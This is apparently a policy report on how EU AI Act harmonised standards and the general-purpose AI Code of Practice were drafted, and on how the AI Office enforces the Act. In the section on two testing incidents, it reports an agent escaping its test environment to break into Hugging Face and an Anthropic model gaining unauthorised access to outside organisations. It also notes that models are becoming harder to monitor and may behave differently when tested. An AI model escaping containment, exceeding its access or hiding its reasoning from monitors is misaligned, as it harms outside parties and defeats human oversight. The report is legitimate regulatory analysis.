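A sensible division of work would have the committee define how to measure a gap and what to report, and have the Commission or the legislature set the largest acceptable gap. Article 41 already lists insufficient attention to fundamental rights as a reason for common specifications. A court hearing a discrimination claim would apply equality law whatever the standard contains, and the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

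### Whether the public can read the results

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice changed the legal position of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated them as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor closely how the standards bodies write them. *Public.Resource.Org* (5 March 2024) concerned a request by two non-profit organisations to the Commission for copies of several standards, including some on toy safety. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

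The ruling should now cover EN 18286, because the Commission has cited it. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the maker of the ranking system had to do can ask the Commission for a copy. This is much better than having to buy the standard, but less convenient than finding a regulation on an official website.

Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but access to the text is more limited and varies by country. The Greek standards body put the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), on its website. Germany's standards body sold its edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from €149.80.

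The minutes and the list of participants are still not public, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission objected that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needs.

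The second objection applies to only part of the proposal. Barring companies from the committee would be a mistake, but publishing each expert's employer would not bar anyone. CEN and CENELEC don't earn money by selling lists of affiliations, so the commercial argument is much stronger for draft texts than for names. Privacy is a better reason for caution, and the committee could address it by publishing the number of experts from each organisation without the experts' names.

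The law on the first objection is unsettled. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman supported the Observatory on openness, encouraging the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

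### How the Code of Practice was written

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to lead four working groups and write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the Scientific Panel, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the one on governance. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other organisations joined the process, which began on 30 September 2024.

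The chairs published drafts of the general-purpose AI code of practice on 14 November and 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. The final version was due by 2 May and came out on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board then assessed it as adequate.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Independent chairs appointed by the AI Office |
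| Who can read the drafts | Committee members, and the public during the enquiry, sometimes for a fee | Everyone, free of charge |
| Who approves the result | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Time from start to result | About 41 months for the first standard | Just over nine months |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Evidence of compliance |

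The comparison of speed is slightly unfair to JTC 21. The Code's chairs did not need national bodies to agree, and they could leave the hardest decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, to each company. JTC 21 has to write requirements that a regulator or notified body can check.

The drafts were open for comment, but not everyone had an equal say. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, about four weeks over Christmas for the second and less than three for the third. A company with a policy department can meet such deadlines more easily than a charity with two employees. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that companies developing the models were invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on large online meetings and written comments.

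The Act gives some support to this arrangement. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The chairs also needed to know which tests a company could run. But those workshops let companies argue against a measure without their critics present, and published minutes would have reduced that advantage.

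### Two provisions that changed

Because the drafts are public, anyone can follow a provision from one version to the next.

The second draft of the Code required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider. They did not restore the duty in the final Code, despite protests from lawmakers who had negotiated the Act.

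The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk gave the chairs a legal reason for the change. The drafts show that the change also benefited the companies, which had less to assess. But no published record links comments to changes, so the drafts do not show whether the chairs acted because the companies persuaded them or because of the definition.

The third draft of the code of practice asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether others had obeyed websites' robots.txt files when collecting datasets from the web. The final copyright chapter has no such measure. Signatories must obey these files when they collect data themselves, but they do not have to check whether others did so for the datasets they obtain from them. This leaves a significant gap for newspapers that have reserved their rights.

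This change came after the last public draft. The chairs worked on the text for another four months without publishing a fourth draft for comment, so rightsholders could object to the deletion only once the Code was final.

The two deletions are evidence that model providers gained from the later stages of drafting, but not that they wrote the rules. Companies did not get everything they wanted. For example, the safety chapter still includes the duty to use independent evaluators.

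The chairs' work ended with the final text, and the Commission now has the most influence over what it means. For example, companies will probably treat the priorities in the Commission's October 2026 analysis of risk responsibilities as a guide to what the AI Office expects.

### If models get harmonised standards too

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it does, the work could move from a process with public drafts to one where the public sees a text only at the enquiry stage. Companies that follow the standard would gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot give, so they would have more reason to influence the standard.

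The Commission would have the most leverage when it requests the standards. Its current request for standards on high-risk AI already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A request for standards on general-purpose AI models could also require them to publish the experts' affiliations and a summary of how they dealt with the main comments. CEN and CENELEC can decline a request, but the Commission could then consider common specifications instead.

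## Whether regulators can check what companies report

A company that follows a standard or the Code of Practice produces test results, risk assessments and incident reports, and it usually runs the tests itself. Regulators therefore need to be able to check whether these documents are accurate. The AI Office has had formal powers to do this for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it began using them in the first four months.

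### Which authority is in charge

Articles 75 and 88 divide enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act for systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| What needs checking | Who enforces the Act |
|---|---|
| A large language model | AI Office |
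| A CV ranker that a software firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A CV ranker from the company that made the model | AI Office |
| An outside employer's use of either ranker | National authority |
| The model company's own software for a medical device or a power grid | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office |

National authorities also keep AI for the courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves.

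This division can slow a case down. Suppose a national authority investigates an employer and comes to suspect the ranker itself, which the maker of the underlying model supplied. The authority must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Office must supply that information, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

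### From a question to a fine

The AI Office has five main tools against the provider of a model, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. It can request documents and other information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk (Article 93).
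4. Under the same article, it can have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can impose a fine (Article 101).

The Office does not always have to use these powers in this order. To check whether a provider complies, it may evaluate a model only if the provider's information was insufficient. The Act sets no such condition when the Office evaluates a model to investigate systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute also describes the power to fine as "free-standing".

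The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before demanding access or measures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law because the Commission can make a company's promises binding and then close the matter.

Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure the Commission requests. The maximum fine is the same for all four, so a company can be fined as much for withholding information as for breaking the rules on models. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers AI systems.

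| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Any of the four grounds for providers of models | €15 million or 3% |

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine for breaches involving AI systems is either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

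### Stronger powers over systems than over models

In 2026, the European Union gave the AI Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises. Under Article 75a, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries will require a judge's permission first. The Office can also order a company not to delete documents.

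Under Article 75b, the Office can accept a company's commitments instead of finding that it broke the law. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave false information. Article 75c adds daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for companies that refuse to cooperate. A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion could owe up to €5 million a day, on top of a possible fine of about €1.1 billion.

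These powers cover systems such as chatbots. The amendment did not extend them to the rules on models, where the Office still relies on requests, access and evaluations. The difference matters most for security, because an official who doubts that a company protects its model weights would want to inspect the data centre. But Article 75a applies only to premises in the EU, and the largest developers are American.

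The Office may be able to get partly around this by inspecting a model developer's European offices in a case about its chatbot, since most large developers sell one. Article 75a limits the use of what the Office finds to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation, so the Office might be able to use the findings to enforce them. A company would probably go to court if it thought the chatbot case was only a pretext.

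### The first four months

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says the Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. A company's engineers may speak more openly in such talks than its lawyers would in a formal reply. But outsiders cannot see what the company promised or whether it kept the promise.

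The first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

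If a company does not answer a request from the Commission, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. It can fine the company even if the company has broken no other rule, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

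By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of a model provider, though four months is a short time for this kind of work. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect in August 2023, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Two incidents during testing

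The Office's most important questions so far concern two incidents from the summer. In one, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The relevant duties under Article 55 are to assess and reduce systemic risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. By signing the Code, both companies also promised to assess the risk that people could lose control of their models or use them to help with cyberattacks.

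Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the Hugging Face incident. According to Gao, the parliamentary negotiator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests became public on 9 October, the same day that dpa-AFX published *KI-Angriffe* (2026) and the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on such incidents.

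In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, and this helps less if the model can do more of the work without writing it down.

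Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence, because the Act excludes testing and development before a product reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the central question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company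 puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then "has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

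The comparison is a good argument for having such a power, but a weaker argument that the Act already grants it. For models, whether the Act applies under Article 2 depends on whether the provider placed the model on the EU market, not on whether the model did harm there. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the agent ran on a version of a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU, because the Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model. If the agent ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, the Commission would need a court to accept a broad reading of the Act. In September the Commission declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

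The Commission could also rely on what the companies did before the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 regulates a company's precautions, but the company can still argue that the article did not yet apply to the model it was testing.

### What outsiders can check in the companies' documents

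Companies send most of their reports only to the AI Office, so outside researchers cannot check them against the Act. The main exception is the summary of training data, which every provider must publish.

Many developers have so far published only thin summaries, or none at all, according to Euractiv. In August the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

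This count does not show how many companies broke the law, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and some companies may have published a summary but ignored an informal letter. A useful audit would list each provider's models with their release dates and have two people score every summary against the Commission's template. It could then distinguish missing summaries from ones with too little detail, and overdue summaries from those not yet due.

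A detailed training summary can help a publisher sue for copyright infringement, so a company has a reason to keep it vague that does not apply to a report on biological weapons. A company's neglect of the summary, which anyone can check, is therefore only limited evidence that it will take even less care with reports that only officials see.

Even a complete summary of training data may be wrong. A newspaper can search its server logs for visits from a company's web crawler and compare them with the domains listed in the summary. This check doesn't work for articles the company obtained in someone else's dataset. Only the AI Office could ask for the underlying records.

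### Staff and outside evaluators

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The often-cited figure of about 35 enforcers seems to cover only one of these teams. Epoch AI counted 12 developers worldwide with models above the compute threshold in mid-2025, so the safety team had about three people per developer.

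The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030. If all 38 new people joined the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total, and they may also have other work.

The 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. In cases about AI systems, the Office can charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation. Fines go into the EU's general budget, not to the Office.

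Outside specialists make up for some of the shortage. The Commission hired METR and EquiStamp in late 2025 to build risk-assessment tools for its officials, according to The Irish Times. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser for model testing and evaluation.

The contracts cover loss of control, a risk that became urgent in the summer, so the Commission chose well. But a contractor has no right to see a company's unreleased model. To run the new tools on such a model, the Commission would need the company's agreement or would have to demand access under Article 92.

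A small office can be effective if it chooses its cases carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. This is sensible for systemic risk, but it would leave little time for the 30 or more companies with unanswered copyright questions.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

People inside a company often know about a problem long before a regulator does. The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting such problems.

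| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Firms that build AI systems on a model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, among others | Breaches involving models, or systems that the Office supervises | Yes |

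The complaints channel for downstream providers opened on 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These firms hold the model's documentation and use the model every day, so they are well placed to notice when the two do not match. They have to give their names when they complain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still fear that the model company will guess who complained.

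The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for uncovering incidents that a company keeps to itself. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*), so employees who used the tool in its first eight months took a considerable risk. Even now, EU law may offer little practical protection to an engineer who works in California for an American company.

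Members of the public have no direct way to complain about a model. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person might complain to a national authority, which can ask the Commission to act if that would help the authority's own work. It is unclear whether the Act allows such complaints about models.

### Readiness in the member states

In the latest count, from March 2026, eight of the 27 member states had notified a contact point for market surveillance. This is only a rough measure of national readiness, because some of the other 19 may have had authorities at work without having notified a contact point, and a notified contact point may be one official with many other duties.

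The delay already matters, even though the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, because national authorities have been responsible for enforcing the transparency duties and most of the prohibitions since August 2026. When that work began, the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

These authorities will have strong powers over high-risk systems. For the tool that ranks job applicants, they can see the documentation, the training and test data, and in some cases the source code. They could also run the tool on thousands of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. This is much easier than testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, but the authority needs staff who know how to do it.

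### How far supervision rests on the companies' word

The November open letter to EU leaders argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. This has been true in practice so far, since the AI Office has asked companies questions and their answers are also self-declarations. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. A request for information does not reveal an incident that a company wants to hide.

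The AI Act gives the AI Office some ways to check what companies report. A company that gives the Office false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, which makes its reply more credible than a claim in a blog post. Employees can anonymously contradict what their company reports. The Office can also test the model, although some claims are much easier to check than others.

| What the company reports | How a regulator could check it | Main difficulty |
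|---|---|---|
| The compute used in training | Compare it with the number of chips and the length of the run | The company keeps those records too |
| The model gives little help with cyberattacks | Repeat the tests with the tools that real users have | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| The weights are safe from theft | Visit the data centre and try to break in | The inspection powers do not cover models or premises outside the EU |
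| It has reported every serious incident | Ask victims and employees | Victims may not know who attacked them |
| A CV ranker treats men and women alike | Run it on matched CVs | Many countries may not have a team that can do it |

The AI Office could already do most of the first two. To check the security of model weights, it needs either the company's cooperation or a change in the law. An independent security firm could inspect the data centre and report to the Office, but only if the company let it in.

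The Commission can defend questioning a company before starting an evaluation, but that defence weakens with each round of questions. Officials who know what tests a company has run can choose better ones of their own, and a company could challenge an evaluation that the Office began without good reason. But the Office has already found the documents on the summer's incidents insufficient, sent formal requests and then asked for more. If the latest answers are also inadequate, it will have a clear legal basis for an evaluation and little reason to send a fourth set of questions.

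### What a first evaluation or decision would show

The AI Office would learn the most by repeating some of a company's own tests on the same version of the model. If it got similar results, it could rely more on that company's later reports. If it found a dangerous ability the company had missed, that would be strong evidence that self-assessment is not enough, at least for that risk. One such evaluation would show little about other companies, so the Office should choose some models at random. Evaluations that follow an incident will mostly show how companies perform when something has already gone wrong.

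A first decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would settle different questions depending on its grounds. A fine for misleading answers would be the easiest to defend in court, since the Commission would only have to compare the answers with the facts. It would also directly improve later reports. To impose a fine for inadequate risk assessment, the Commission would have to establish what counts as adequate, which Article 55 does not define, and persuade a court that the Act covers a model still in testing.

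The Commission might instead accept binding commitments, such as stricter isolation of test environments. That could make the models safer sooner than years of litigation would, but it would not settle whether the Act applies to escapes from testing, so another company could raise the same defence. Outsiders might also learn less, because the 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches for AI systems but not for models.
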